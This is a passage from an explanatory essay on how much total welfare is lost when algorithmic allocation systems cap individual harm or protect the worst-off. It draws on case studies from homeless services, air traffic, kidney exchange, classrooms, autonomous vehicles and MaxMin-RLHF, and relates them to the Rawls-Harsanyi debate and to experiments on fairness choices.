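A price cap shows how misleading such a figure can be. Suppose a seller with no production costs sells 100 − p units at a price of p. *Consumer surplus* is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay.

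| | Price | Units sold | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| Price cap of 30 | 30 | 70 | 2,100 | 2,450 | 4,550 |

The cap reduces profit by 16 per cent and raises total welfare by 21 per cent. A study that measured only profit would report a positive price of fairness, even though the cap makes the group as a whole better off.

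In *Learning Fair Demand Models*, Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026) report profit, consumer surplus and their sum separately for sellers that set prices by algorithm. They find conditions under which protecting the worst-off customers raises all three. Profit can rise because the seller works from an estimate of demand and may be charging too much by mistake.

A cap on harm can never reduce total harm below the utilitarian optimum. But an operator that maximises profit usually does not start there, so a cap may move its decision closer to that optimum. The factor-n bound still limits how much more total harm the capped decision can cause than the decision the operator would otherwise have made, because the proof works for any decision that breaks the cap, whatever the operator is trying to maximise. There is no limit relative to the least harmful decision available, because a profitable decision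 may be far more harmful than that one, with or without a cap.

When the figures count benefit, the bound for max-min fairness also holds at the highest possible floor, because its proof uses only the fact that everyone gets at least that much. The more encouraging result for partial floors, that guaranteeing half of the best possible minimum loses less than half of the total benefit, no longer holds. It assumes that the operator chooses the best decision that meets the guarantee, but a profit-maximising operator might meet the guarantee and waste the remaining benefit.

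### False reports and missing people

If a system relies on what people tell it, a cap lets anyone block a plan by reporting a large enough harm. Suppose the cap is 7 units per person. Plan A harms one of ten people by 0.1 units and the others not at all, while plan B spares that person and harms each of the other nine by 4. If the person harmed by plan A reports a harm of 10 units, the system must choose plan B. The lie saves that person 0.1 units of harm and raises total harm from 0.1 to 36, a factor of 360. Calculated from the reported harms, the factor is only 3.6.

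The factor-n bound therefore fails for true harms, even when people lie only to help themselves. The proof requires that somebody would really bear more than t without the cap, but here nobody would.

Operators can avoid some of this by measuring harm instead of asking about it. An airline can't easily exaggerate how many minutes late its flights were, although it can still exaggerate how much each minute of delay costs it. People may also change their behaviour to influence what the system measures, a problem that Jabbari and Wang leave for future work.

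Another protection is a round-robin, in which people take turns receiving a time slot. *Patience ensures fairness* (2023) notes that this gives people a reason to report their preferences honestly. Claiming a greater need doesn't earn anyone an extra turn. But a round-robin also can't give extra turns to someone whose need really is greater, so it may lose some total welfare that a system could have kept by responding to honestly reported needs.

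People missing from the model are a harder problem, because the system has no figures for them. Suppose a navigation system can send ten drivers along a main road, which harms one of them by 10 units, or through a residential street, which harms each of them by 1.5. A cap of 7 units per person forces the second choice. The drivers' total harm rises from 10 to 15, so the operator reports that harm increased by a factor of 1.5. If the traffic also harms 200 residents by 2 units each through noise and danger, the true total is 415. That is 41.5 times the original total, and the limit for ten stakeholders is 10 times.

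The cap also does not limit the harm to any resident. The operator can restore both the protection and the bound by adding the residents to the model. Here the harm to each resident is already within the cap, so the decision stays the same, but n rises from 10 to 210 and the reported price rises from 1.5 to 41.5.

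## What has protecting the worst-off cost where it was measured?

Where researchers have measured it, protecting people from large harms has usually reduced total welfare by much less than the worst-case bounds allow. In a simulation of homeless services, a true cap raised total expected harm by about 1 per cent. Max-min fairness between airlines reduced the achievable benefit by 6 to 31 per cent, depending on the day and on whose delay the researchers counted. These figures come from recalculating past decisions, not from running systems. No operator of a deployed AI system appears to have published figures on how a cap on individual harm affects total welfare.

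Few of the studies tested an actual cap. Most tested rules that give priority to the worst-off or limit inequality between groups, and these can reduce total welfare by more or less than a cap would.

### A cap on how much worse off a household may become

The closest thing to a measurement of the welfare lost to a cap comes from St. Louis. *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Homeless Services* (Kube, Das and Fowler, 2023) studied 10,043 households that entered the city's homeless services between October 2009 and December 2012. Each household had received emergency shelter, transitional housing, rapid rehousing or help to avoid losing its home (prevention). A statistical model predicted each household's chance of returning within two years under each service. An optimiser then reassigned each week's arrivals to minimise the expected number of returns, without giving any service more households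 than it had actually taken that week.

The reassignment helped many households and hurt others, so Kube and colleagues added a limit. No household could move to a service that raised its predicted chance of returning by more than 5 percentage points compared with its original service.

| Assignment | Expected returns | Households with a lower risk than originally | Same service | Households with a higher risk |
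|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,855 | – | 10,043 | – |
| Lowest total, no cap | 2,611 | 3,522 | 4,388 | 2,133 |
| Lowest total, 5-point cap | 2,644 | 2,619 | 5,746 | 1,678 |

The cap raises expected returns from 2,611 to 2,644, a factor of 1.013. It is a true cap, but each household has its own limit, which depends on the service it started with. It limits only expected harm, since each household in the end either returns or doesn't.

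The general formula for personal caps is too loose to be useful here. In an average week, with about 60 households, it would allow total harm to rise more than twentyfold. The original assignment gives a much tighter limit because it meets every household's cap by construction, so the capped total can't exceed 2,855, which is 9.3 per cent above the minimum. The same reasoning works whenever a cap requires only that no one end up much worse off than now, because current practice always meets it.

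The figure of 1.3 per cent still makes the loss look small, because most of the 2,611 returns would have happened under any assignment. In a larger set of 13,940 households, the model predicted a return rate of 25 per cent even if every household could have the service that suited it best, with no limit on places. Among the 10,043 households, with limited places, the best achievable rate was 26 per cent. The share of the improvement lost to the cap is more informative. Reassignment prevents 244 expected returns without the cap and 211 with it, a loss of 13.5 per cent.

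Even that share depends on the baseline. Kube and colleagues report that reassignment reduces returns by 5.57 per cent without the cap and 4.36 per cent with it. Those percentages match a comparison with the 2,765 households that actually returned, not with the 2,855 that the model predicted for the original assignment. Comparing the predicted returns before and after reassignment gives reductions of 8.5 and 7.4 per cent. The cap leads to 33 extra returns with either baseline, but they amount to 21 per cent of the improvement measured from actual returns and 13.5 per cent of the improvement measured from predicted returns.

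Tightening the limit to 1 point still left a modest improvement over the original assignment. So, under the model's estimates, a city could promise almost every household that it would be no worse off and still prevent some returns.

The cap on losses probably protected mainly better-off households, at the expense of needier ones. The households that lost from the uncapped reassignment had an average monthly income of about $2,009, against $872 for those that gained. Of the households that were already homeless on arrival, 80 per cent gained and 10 per cent lost, so the optimiser was already helping needier households without the cap. The cap kept a household with a 10 per cent risk from rising above 15 per cent, but it did not guarantee any improvement for a household with a 60 per cent risk. An operator who wanted to protect the worst-off would need a common limit on the risk itself, and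 Kube and colleagues did not measure how much welfare such a limit would lose.

The model was also much worse at identifying which households would return than at predicting the total. In tests on households it had not seen, the returns it predicted added up almost exactly to the true number, but it flagged only about a third of the households that did return. A 5-point limit on predicted risk therefore only roughly limits true risk. Kube and colleagues also warn that the records may omit factors that influenced both which service households got and how they fared, in which case the gains from reassignment would be smaller than they look.

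Nobody ran the city's services this way. In a later preprint on St. Louis, Kube (2023) says resource constraints rule out fully automated allocation, and proposes giving communities predictions for groups of households as extra evidence when they set priorities.

### Helping the neediest first

Many American homeless services use a simpler rule than a cap and give places to the most vulnerable people first. How much total welfare this loses depends on whether the people in greatest need also benefit most from help.

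Suppose there are ten places for twenty households. For ten of the households, a place cuts the chance of becoming homeless again from 60 per cent to 50 per cent. For the other ten, it cuts the chance from 30 per cent to 5 per cent.

| Who gets the places | Expected returns | Returns prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | – |
| The neediest ten | 8 | 1 |
| The ten who gain most | 6.5 | 2.5 |

Putting the neediest first loses 60 per cent of the benefit but raises total harm by only 23 per cent. If a place cut the neediest households' risk from 60 per cent to 30 per cent, rather than to 50 per cent, they would also gain the most, and putting them first would lose no benefit.

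Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, describes work by Nguyen, Das and Garnett (2021) that compares helping the neediest first with giving priority to whoever would improve the most. Medics follow the second rule in wartime triage, where people who will recover anyway and people beyond saving both wait. The triage rule often lost less total welfare than putting the most vulnerable first, as expected, since it tracks the total more closely. It maximizes total welfare when there is a single kind of resource, as in the table, but can fall short when there are several kinds of service, because giving someone the place they would gain most from may deprive somebody else of a place with no good substitute. In experiments on both synthetic data and data on homeless services, losses were usually well below the worst-case bounds.

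Neither principle caps harm, because a priority rule determines who goes first but doesn't limit how badly off the people who go last may end up.

Limits on inequality between groups can also cause little loss. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) studies housing for homeless people in Los Angeles, where people and homes arrive one after another. Requiring fairness by race, either in who gets housing or in how people fare afterwards, caused very little loss there. That result doesn't carry over to limits on inequality in general. In the German lending example from Gupta and colleagues, equality between groups cost the lender far more than priority for the worst-off group did. If the lender had to apply the same threshold to everyone, it could not get close to equality without a substantial loss, but separate thresholds for each group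 made near-equality possible.

### Four airlines on two bad days

The air traffic study by Bertsimas and colleagues is unusual in reporting both measured losses and the theoretical limit. They took two days when bad weather disrupted flights across the United States, and rescheduled the four airlines' flights at 54 airports. The benefit is again the delay each airline avoids, with a minute in the air counting as much as a minute and a half on the ground.

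The rule was max-min fairness between airlines, which gives priority to the worst-off airline rather than capping the harm to it. The losses below follow from the savings Bertsimas and colleagues report for each airline.

| Day | What counts | Largest total saving | Saving under max-min fairness | Loss | Worst-case limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2005 | flight-minutes | 4,230 | 3,870 | 8.5% | 36% |
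| 27 July 2006 | flight-minutes | 3,337.5 | 3,150 | 5.6% | 36% |
| 13 May 2005 | thousands of passenger-minutes | 575.7 | 397.8 | 30.9% | 53% |
| 27 July 2006 | thousands of passenger-minutes | 445.6 | 326.4 | 26.8% | 53% |

The loss is less than a quarter of what the theorem allows when measured by flight delay, but more than half when measured by passenger delay. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the other two, so the schedule with the lowest passenger delay gave the entire saving to those two fuller airlines. Max-min fairness required moving much of that saving to the other two, where each minute saved benefited fewer passengers.

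The totals don't show what the protection achieved for individual airlines. On the May day, the schedule with the least flight delay saved Airline 4 about 2,250 minutes and Airline 1 none.

| | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Airline 3 | Airline 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved, lowest total delay | 0 | 990 | 990 | 2,250 |
| Minutes saved, max-min fairness | 967.5 | 967.5 | 967.5 | 967.5 |

Airline 1 gains about 16 hours and the other three together lose about 22, so the whole system loses six hours. But Airline 1 would have good reason to refuse the first schedule, and no one benefits from a schedule that an airline blocks.

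Six hours is also very little compared with the delay that remained. The four airlines had 46,821 minutes of delay that day under the FAA's usual priorities. Minimising the total would have reduced this to 42,591 minutes, and max-min fairness to 42,951. Counted as harm, the fair schedule is therefore 0.8 per cent worse than the schedule that minimises the total, or 3.8 per cent worse when measured by passenger delay. The 30.9 per cent loss and the 3.8 per cent increase are the same 177,900 passenger-minutes.

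Bertsimas and colleagues did not impose a true floor, but their data also limit how much one could have lost. One of their softer rules, α-fairness with α = 0.5, saved every airline at least 802.5 minutes on the May day and 4,020 minutes in total. That schedule meets any floor of up to 802.5 minutes per airline, so such a floor would have lost at most 5 per cent. Measured in passenger delay, the loss from a floor of about half the highest possible would have been at most 14 per cent.

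Bertsimas and colleagues would prefer the FAA to choose its rule from the worst-case bounds rather than from measurements like these, because airlines would argue about which past days to include, and a rule tuned to old storms might do badly in a new kind of storm. But relying on the bounds can lead to needless caution. A manager willing to lose up to 20 per cent of the saving would reject max-min fairness, because the bound allows a loss of 36 per cent, and would settle for α = 0.5. That choice would have been too cautious by flight delay, since full max-min fairness lost less than 9 per cent on both days, but justified by passenger delay, since max-min fairness lost more than 25 per cent on both days and α = 0.5 lost about 15.

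Two days are a small sample, even if Bertsimas and colleagues call them representative. The stakeholders were airlines, so these results set no limit on the delay of any single flight.

### Kidneys and classrooms

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney they can't accept. In a *kidney exchange*, these patients swap donors. *Highly sensitised* patients, whose immune systems would reject most kidneys, are hard to match, and exchanges that maximise the number of transplants, or come close to it, tend to leave them out. Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014), in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*, examined how much giving these patients priority would reduce the number of transplants.

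Suppose three patients can all get transplants by exchanging donors in a ring, and a fourth, highly sensitised patient can swap only with one of the three. Giving the fourth patient priority breaks the ring and leaves two transplants instead of three, a loss of a third. In a large pool, the two patients left over can probably find other partners, so the loss shrinks. Dickerson and colleagues found a small loss in the standard theoretical model, which treats the pool as large and compatibility as random. Real pools are smaller and hard-to-match patients accumulate in them, so the model may well underestimate the loss.

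McElfresh and Dickerson's (2018) rule gives priority to disadvantaged patients unless this would reduce the overall benefit too much, in which case it maximises the total. The exchange decides in advance how much benefit it is willing to lose. This bounds the loss, but patients have no guarantee of protection, because the priority lapses when keeping it would reduce the total most. A cap on harm instead fixes the protection in advance and leaves the size of the loss open.

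When a district allocates classrooms, the measured loss depends heavily on what the district counts. *Leximin Allocations in the Real World* (Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah, 2018) considers schools that each request a certain number of spare classrooms and have no use for fewer. It applies max-min fairness to the schools' chances, using a lottery that makes the smallest probability of getting a full request as high as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

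Suppose a building has 10 spare rooms, ten schools want one room each, and a hundred schools want all ten. The lottery gives every school a 1 in 101 chance, because the ten small schools can share the building whenever none of the large ones wins it. All ten rooms are always used, so the lottery loses nothing when the measure is rooms filled. It loses 89 per cent when the measure is schools served, since it serves 1.09 on average and could have served ten. The limit on the loss for 110 stakeholders with equal maxima is 96.4 per cent.

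Kurokawa and colleagues prove that, averaged over the lottery, their method fills at least a quarter of the rooms that any non-wasteful allocation could fill. They suspect the true figure is a half, and the lottery filled at least half in every one of the millions of random problems they generated. No such guarantee is possible for the number of schools served, as the example suggests. With more rooms and proportionally more competition, the share served falls towards zero.

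These figures are averages over the draw, and a single draw can go much worse. In another of their constructions, scaled to a building with 10 rooms and one with 100, the lottery can fill only 11 of the 110 rooms and serve 2 schools when it could have served 11. If the draws for the two buildings are independent, this happens one time in three.

There is some compensation. No school, and no group of schools, can do better under this lottery by misstating what it needs. A district that simply tried to fill as many rooms as possible would give schools a reason to lie, so the maximum against which the loss is measured may not be available in practice. (Serving as many schools as possible, with ties broken at random, also keeps schools honest, but in the building above it would never serve a large one.)

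### Automated vehicles

A self-driving car distributes risk among the people around it. If it gives a cyclist more room, it moves closer to oncoming traffic. In 2023, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp published a planning algorithm that takes into account several ethical principles, including the total risk to everyone, priority for the person at greatest risk, and a maximum acceptable risk. They tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios.

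The maximum caps each person's risk, whereas the priority only gives extra weight to the greatest individual risk. Suppose one path exposes a cyclist to 4 units of risk and two other people to half a unit each, for a total of 5. Another path exposes each of them to 3 units, for a total of 9. A planner that adds extra weight w for the greatest individual risk compares 5 + 4w with 9 + 3w, so it chooses the second path, which protects the cyclist, only if w is above 4. A cap of 3.5 units rules out the first path whatever the weight, and multiplies total risk by 1.8. With three people, the factor-n bound would allow total risk to be multiplied by up to 3.

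To measure how much the cap adds to total risk, a researcher would have to run the same planner through the same scenarios twice, with the same weights, and remove only the maximum the second time. Comparing the full planner with a car that looks after its own passengers wouldn't measure this, because such a car isn't minimising total risk. The planner might have both a lower total risk and a lower worst individual risk than that car, even if the cap raised the planner's total risk.

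Here too, an average can hide large increases in risk. In ordinary traffic nobody comes near the limit, so the cap changes nothing. If all scenarios carry equal risk without the cap, and the cap binds in 20 out of 2,000 and doubles the total risk in each, the average rises by only 1 per cent. Anyone deciding whether to impose the cap would want to see those 20 scenarios separately.

### Language models

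The same problem with baselines affects the best-known early attempt to protect minorities among a language model's users. Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people disagree, a single reward model tends to predict the majority's choices.

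Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an alternative called MaxMin-RLHF in 2024. It sorts people into groups with similar preferences, learns a separate reward model for each group, and trains the language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. This applies max-min fairness between groups but does not cap how badly the model may serve any one person. In their experiments, the win rate for the minority's preferred kind of answer rose by more than 33 per cent, without harm to the majority, and the average win rate across groups rose by more than 16 per cent. The larger model they used had 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

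No rule can produce a higher average than the utilitarian optimum, so if the average went up, ordinary RLHF must have been below that optimum. Anyone who uses a single reward model can therefore help the minority by switching, without making the majority worse off. But the increase does not show how much the average user would lose compared with a model trained to maximise average satisfaction across the same groups.

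The possible size of that loss depends on whether there is an answer that both groups like. Suppose 90 per cent of users want short answers and 10 per cent want long ones, the model can't tell which group a user belongs to, and a user's satisfaction is 1 with the right length and 0 with the wrong one. Always writing short answers gives an average satisfaction of 0.9. Max-min fairness requires a coin toss between short and long, which gives an average of 0.5, or 44 per cent less. This is the largest possible loss in any convex problem with two groups of these sizes, if everyone's maximum satisfaction is the same.

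If some medium-length answer gives every user a satisfaction of 0.85, the loss is less than 6 per cent. If the model can find out which length a user prefers, by asking or from earlier conversations, it can give everyone what they want with no trade-off.

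## Is the protection worth its price?

In St. Louis, the cap that shielded households from large increases in risk would have led to 33 more expected returns to homelessness. Whether a city should accept those additional returns depends on whether smaller harms to many people can outweigh a large harm to one, and philosophers and economists have long disagreed about that.

### Rawls and Harsanyi

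In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, meaning without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position. He argues that they would first secure equal basic rights, then allow economic inequalities only if these benefit the least advantaged, a rule known as the *difference principle*. They would not agree to maximise total welfare, because nobody has a reason to accept a lasting loss just so that others can gain more. Rawls therefore holds that an institution cannot be justified on the grounds that "the hardships of some are offset by a greater good ...".

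The argument uses the *maximin* rule, which ranks options by their worst possible outcome. Rawls thinks it suits special situations, in which the person choosing can't estimate the odds, cares little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options intolerable. These conditions also give a rough test of whether a cap is justified. A five-hour flight delay hardly meets any of them, while losing the only treatment for a fatal illness clearly meets the last.

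The economist John Harsanyi accepted the veil of ignorance but rejected maximin. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) gives the example of someone in New York who can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The flight might crash, so maximin requires taking the dull job, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi thinks a rational person would instead weigh each outcome by its probability.

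Behind the veil, that leads to the utilitarian rule of minimizing total harm. Someone with an equal chance of being any of n people has an expected harm equal to the total divided by n, so the decision with the least total harm also has the least expected harm. In the example with ten people and two plans, plan A gives everyone a one-in-ten chance of 10 units of harm, an expected harm of 1, while plan B gives everyone 4 units for certain. The price of the cap, 4, is therefore also the factor by which it raises the expected harm of a person who doesn't know which of the ten they will be.

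If the units are minutes or dollars, that person might still prefer plan B, since one very long delay can matter more than several short ones. Harsanyi's units are meant to reflect this already, by measuring how much each outcome matters to the person who gets it. On that scale, giving extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome would count its badness twice.

Harsanyi also objects to what maximin demands of everyone else. Suppose a society can use spare resources either to teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent or to provide training that would slightly help a person with a severe intellectual disability. The difference principle requires the training, even if it is so expensive that many other people have to go without higher education.

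Another of Harsanyi's examples is less convincing. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle favours the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. But whoever goes without the drug dies. If welfare is measured as remaining life, the worst-off person gets nothing either way, so the max-min choice depends on the second worst-off. The drug then goes to the healthy patient, who would live longer with it.

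Rawls anticipated the general objection. He admitted it seems extraordinary that a billion-dollar gain for the better-off should depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny, but he replied that real societies never face such choices. The difference principle applies to a society's main institutions, not to every allocation of goods, and it operates alongside equal liberties and fair opportunity, which limit inequalities.

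### Comparing individual complaints

The contractualist T. M. Scanlon rejects adding up different people's harms and instead compares one person's complaint with another's. In his best-known example, quoted in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006), a man called Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. His injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait until the match ends, but it has an hour to run.

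Scanlon thinks they should rescue Jones now, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint that comes close to his. Bertram doubts that many people outside the Harvard philosophy department share this conviction. For a utilitarian, the answer depends on the size of the audience. If waiting would cause Jones 1,000 units of harm and an interruption would cause each viewer 0.01, the totals are equal at 100,000 viewers. With more viewers, the utilitarian leaves Jones where he is.

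But the number of people affected does seem to matter in other cases. Politika compares the transmitter room with a choice between rescuing one person and rescuing two, where most people agree with the utilitarian that saving two is better. Comparing one person's complaint with another's produces only a tie. This method does worse when the harms are nearly equal. If one option puts 10 units of harm on one person and another puts 9 units on each of a thousand people, the person facing 10 has the strongest complaint, so the thousand must bear 9 each.

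A compromise called the *Relevance View* lets smaller harms add up against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in size. The thousand people can then outweigh the one, but the football fans can't outweigh Jones. Van Gils finds that every version works only when at most two groups have competing claims, which is a serious limitation for a system whose decisions affect many groups in different ways. Van Gils recommends a different solution that handles any number of groups but can't justify Scanlon's verdict about Jones.

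Scanlon has become less confident too. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he says that his two main contributions to the idea that we must be able to justify our actions to others "may well have been mistakes". The first was building a specific moral theory on that idea.

### A floor with totals above it

A system that minimises total harm under a cap follows a kind of *floor-constrained utilitarianism*. It chooses the option with the highest total welfare among those that leave nobody below the floor, however much more welfare another option would produce. Harsanyi's education example, shown below with invented welfare levels, illustrates how this differs from maximin.

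| Use of the resources | Talented student | Person with a disability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher mathematics | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Training | 60 | 21 | 81 |

Maximin always chooses the training. A floor of 20 or lower permits the mathematics, so the rule chooses the option with the larger total. A floor of 21 requires the training, and neither option meets a higher floor. Harsanyi's objection therefore applies to the rule only if the floor is above 20 and no higher than 21, but then it applies in full. If a thousand students could each gain 30 units from the mathematics, a floor of 21 would still require the training, for a net loss of 29,999 units.

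Such a floor also gives Scanlon's answer about Jones if Jones's pain exceeds the cap, and it works with any number of groups. But it does no better than Scanlon's view when harms are nearly equal. For example, a cap of 9.5 requires choosing the option that harms a thousand people by 9 units each.

One argument for a floor over maximin is that people want insurance against disaster. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) quotes the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought Rawls's arguments supported insuring against calamity rather than maximin. People insure their houses because losing one with no money for another would be a disaster. Once the worst outcome is tolerable, that reason doesn't justify improving it further regardless of what they must give up elsewhere.

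According to *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025), Rawls thought the strongest rival to the difference principle was a rule of this kind, which he called *restricted utility*. It maximises average utility subject to a social minimum. Rawls later argued against it by appealing to reciprocity, the idea that everyone should benefit compared with an equal division.

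Otsuka argues that reciprocity in this sense supports restricted utility equally well. Suppose two groups of equal size could each have an income of 10 under an equal division. The difference principle would give the worse-off group 20 and the better-off group 30, while restricted utility with a minimum of 15 would give them 16 and 60. Both groups get more than 10 either way. Rawls reaches the difference principle's outcome by starting from equality and raising everyone's income until any further change would hurt somebody. But a society could instead compare equality with restricted utility's outcome first. Moving from there to the difference principle's outcome would also hurt somebody, since the better-off group's income would fall from 60 to 30.

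Otsuka still defends the difference principle, arguing that it matters how well off particular people are compared with how well off they could have been. The worse-off group could have had 20 instead of 16, which gives them a complaint that we would overlook if we compared their position with equality.

### What a bound adds to the argument

A bound on the loss matters to people who would give up some total welfare to protect the worst-off person, but not an unlimited amount. Harsanyi would reject any loss if welfare is measured in the right units, while someone who refuses to add up harms would accept the loss however large it was.

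Rawls bases his claim that the extreme cases don't arise on facts about a competitive economy with open opportunities, but nothing similar restricts the options of a system that routes trucks or allocates appointments. In some problems, the structure of the options limits the loss. With linear congestion and a single origin and destination, for example, capping journey times never adds more than a third to total travel time. The loss has no such limit in the example of the highway with one truck and many local drivers.

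But even when the price is low, a cap can add far more travel time than it saves. In the example with the bridge and the ring road, a cap of 40 minutes multiplied total travel time by only 1.31. It saved one minute for each of the 1,950 drivers on the ring road and added 19.5 minutes for each of the 2,050 on the bridge. Together, the bridge drivers lost more than 20 minutes for every minute saved. If the ring road took 40.01 minutes instead of 41, the price would still be below 4/3, but they would lose about 2,000 minutes for every minute saved. Harsanyi's objection is about this ratio, which the bounds on the price don't limit.

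A better theorem couldn't settle what rate is acceptable either. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals, not a technical point of decision theory. Harsanyi assumed an equal chance of being anyone to express an ideal of impersonality, in which it doesn't matter who gets what. Rawls left probabilities out because he wanted to represent people as autonomous and bound by reciprocity.

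### A penalty instead of a limit

An operator who accepts Harsanyi's objection can replace the cap with a graded penalty. Harm up to a threshold t counts once, and each unit above t counts an additional w times. The system then minimises

total harm + w × (total excess above t).

Unlike a hard cap, this rule limits both the rate of exchange and the price.

1. The system departs from the utilitarian optimum only if the reduction in the penalty is at least as large as the increase in total harm. Each unit of excess it removes therefore raises total harm by at most w units.
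2. The excess at the utilitarian optimum can't be larger than the total harm there, so the penalty is at most w times that total. The price is therefore at most 1 + w.

With w = 9, total harm can never exceed ten times its minimum, even with a hundred million users. The penalty can also allow slightly more harm to the worst-off person when that greatly reduces the total. If plan A put 4.01 units of harm on one person and plan B put 4 on each of ten, a hard cap of 4 would require plan B. The penalty adds 0.09 to plan A's total of 4.01, and the resulting 4.10 is still far below plan B's 40, so the system chooses plan A.

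In exchange, the operator gives up the guarantee. In the original example, plan A puts 10 units on one person, 3 more than a threshold of 7. With w = 9, plan A scores 37, below plan B's 40, so that person bears all 10 units. Jones loses his guarantee too. If the threshold is 100 units, leaving him in the transmitter room scores 1,000 + 9 × 900 = 9,100, so the system rescues him only if there are fewer than 910,000 viewers. Raising w increases the number of viewers needed to outweigh him, but that number is always finite.

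Rawls gives another reason to prefer a firm limit. He argues that people behind the veil of ignorance would rather secure their basic liberties directly than have them depend on uncertain calculations about total welfare, and that they would value being able to publicly assure one another that these liberties are safe. The argument is strongest for basic rights and much weaker for minutes of delay. But any promise to users also gives more assurance if they can check that it was kept. A passenger can check whether a delay exceeded three and a half hours, but not whether a penalty was large enough to outweigh everyone else's delays.

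### What people choose

Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi in the laboratory. They and their colleagues ran 98 experiments with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. The students studied four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average subject to a floor, and maximise the average subject to a limit on the gap between rich and poor. They had to pass a test on these principles. In the basic version, each group then tried to agree unanimously on one. The students knew that the chosen principle would govern their pay and that chance would decide whether each of them got a high or a low income.

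Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, one chose to maximise the lowest income and ten chose to maximise the average. About three in four chose to maximise the average with a floor on incomes. In discussions, students said they didn't want anyone to starve, but people should keep an incentive to work.

One of the practice problems shows why someone might want a floor. The averages here are calculated assuming that each of the problem's five income classes has the same number of people.

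| Distribution | Lowest income | Highest income | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

A floor of $14,000 leads to the third distribution, whose average is less than 2 per cent below the largest. Maximising the lowest income leads to the fourth, whose average is 16 per cent below the largest. But the groups didn't know which distributions were available when they made their joint choice, so they couldn't work out how much a floor would cost them.

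The groups that agreed on a floor set it at different levels. The average was between about $10,000 and $11,000 at the three North American universities but nearly $20,000 in Warsaw. All seven groups that failed to agree were in Poland, where the organisers had mistakenly ended discussions after five minutes.

The participants were students playing for small sums, and they still knew who they were, which Rawls's veil would hide. Frohlich and Oppenheimer varied the design to check some of these points, for example by removing every mention of justice or describing the payoffs as losses from a $40 credit. Framing remains a concern because Michaelson (2015) found in *Biases in choices about fairness* that several biases that distort people's choices about risk also affect their judgements of fair distribution.

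Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked a similar question about an AI assistant in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analyzed data from 2,101 of them. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of unequal quality, and chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible. Some knew which field they would have when they chose, while others chose behind the veil of ignorance, without knowing their field.

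In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were significantly more likely to help the disadvantaged. Their odds of doing so were about two to nine times as high, although the largest figure came from a small study and is very uncertain. In the second study the odds were 2.6 times as high, which would raise a share of 50 per cent to about 72. The effect was not significant in the fifth study, where the principles were labelled "A" and "B" and participants saw only charts of the outcomes.

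Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people would stick to their choice once they knew it would leave them worse off. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged repeated that choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had made it knowing their position. The veil made no such difference to those who had chosen to maximise the harvest, of whom 29 per cent repeated their choice if they had made it behind the veil and 33 per cent if they had known their position.

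All of these results come from one simple game. The other three members of each participant's group were bots, but participants knew this only in the fourth study. The researchers told PsyPost (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023) that they would like to see the results tested with other uses of AI and in other cultures.

Most of Weidinger and colleagues' participants behind the veil put the worst-off first, whereas only one of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's 81 groups did. These results may not conflict, because Weidinger and colleagues didn't offer a floor, though they suggest testing one. Suppose somebody wants every player to have at least 15 trees and otherwise wants the largest harvest. That person will choose to help the disadvantaged if the poorest field yields 5 trees and the assistant could add 10, but will choose to maximise if the poorest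 field already yields 20.
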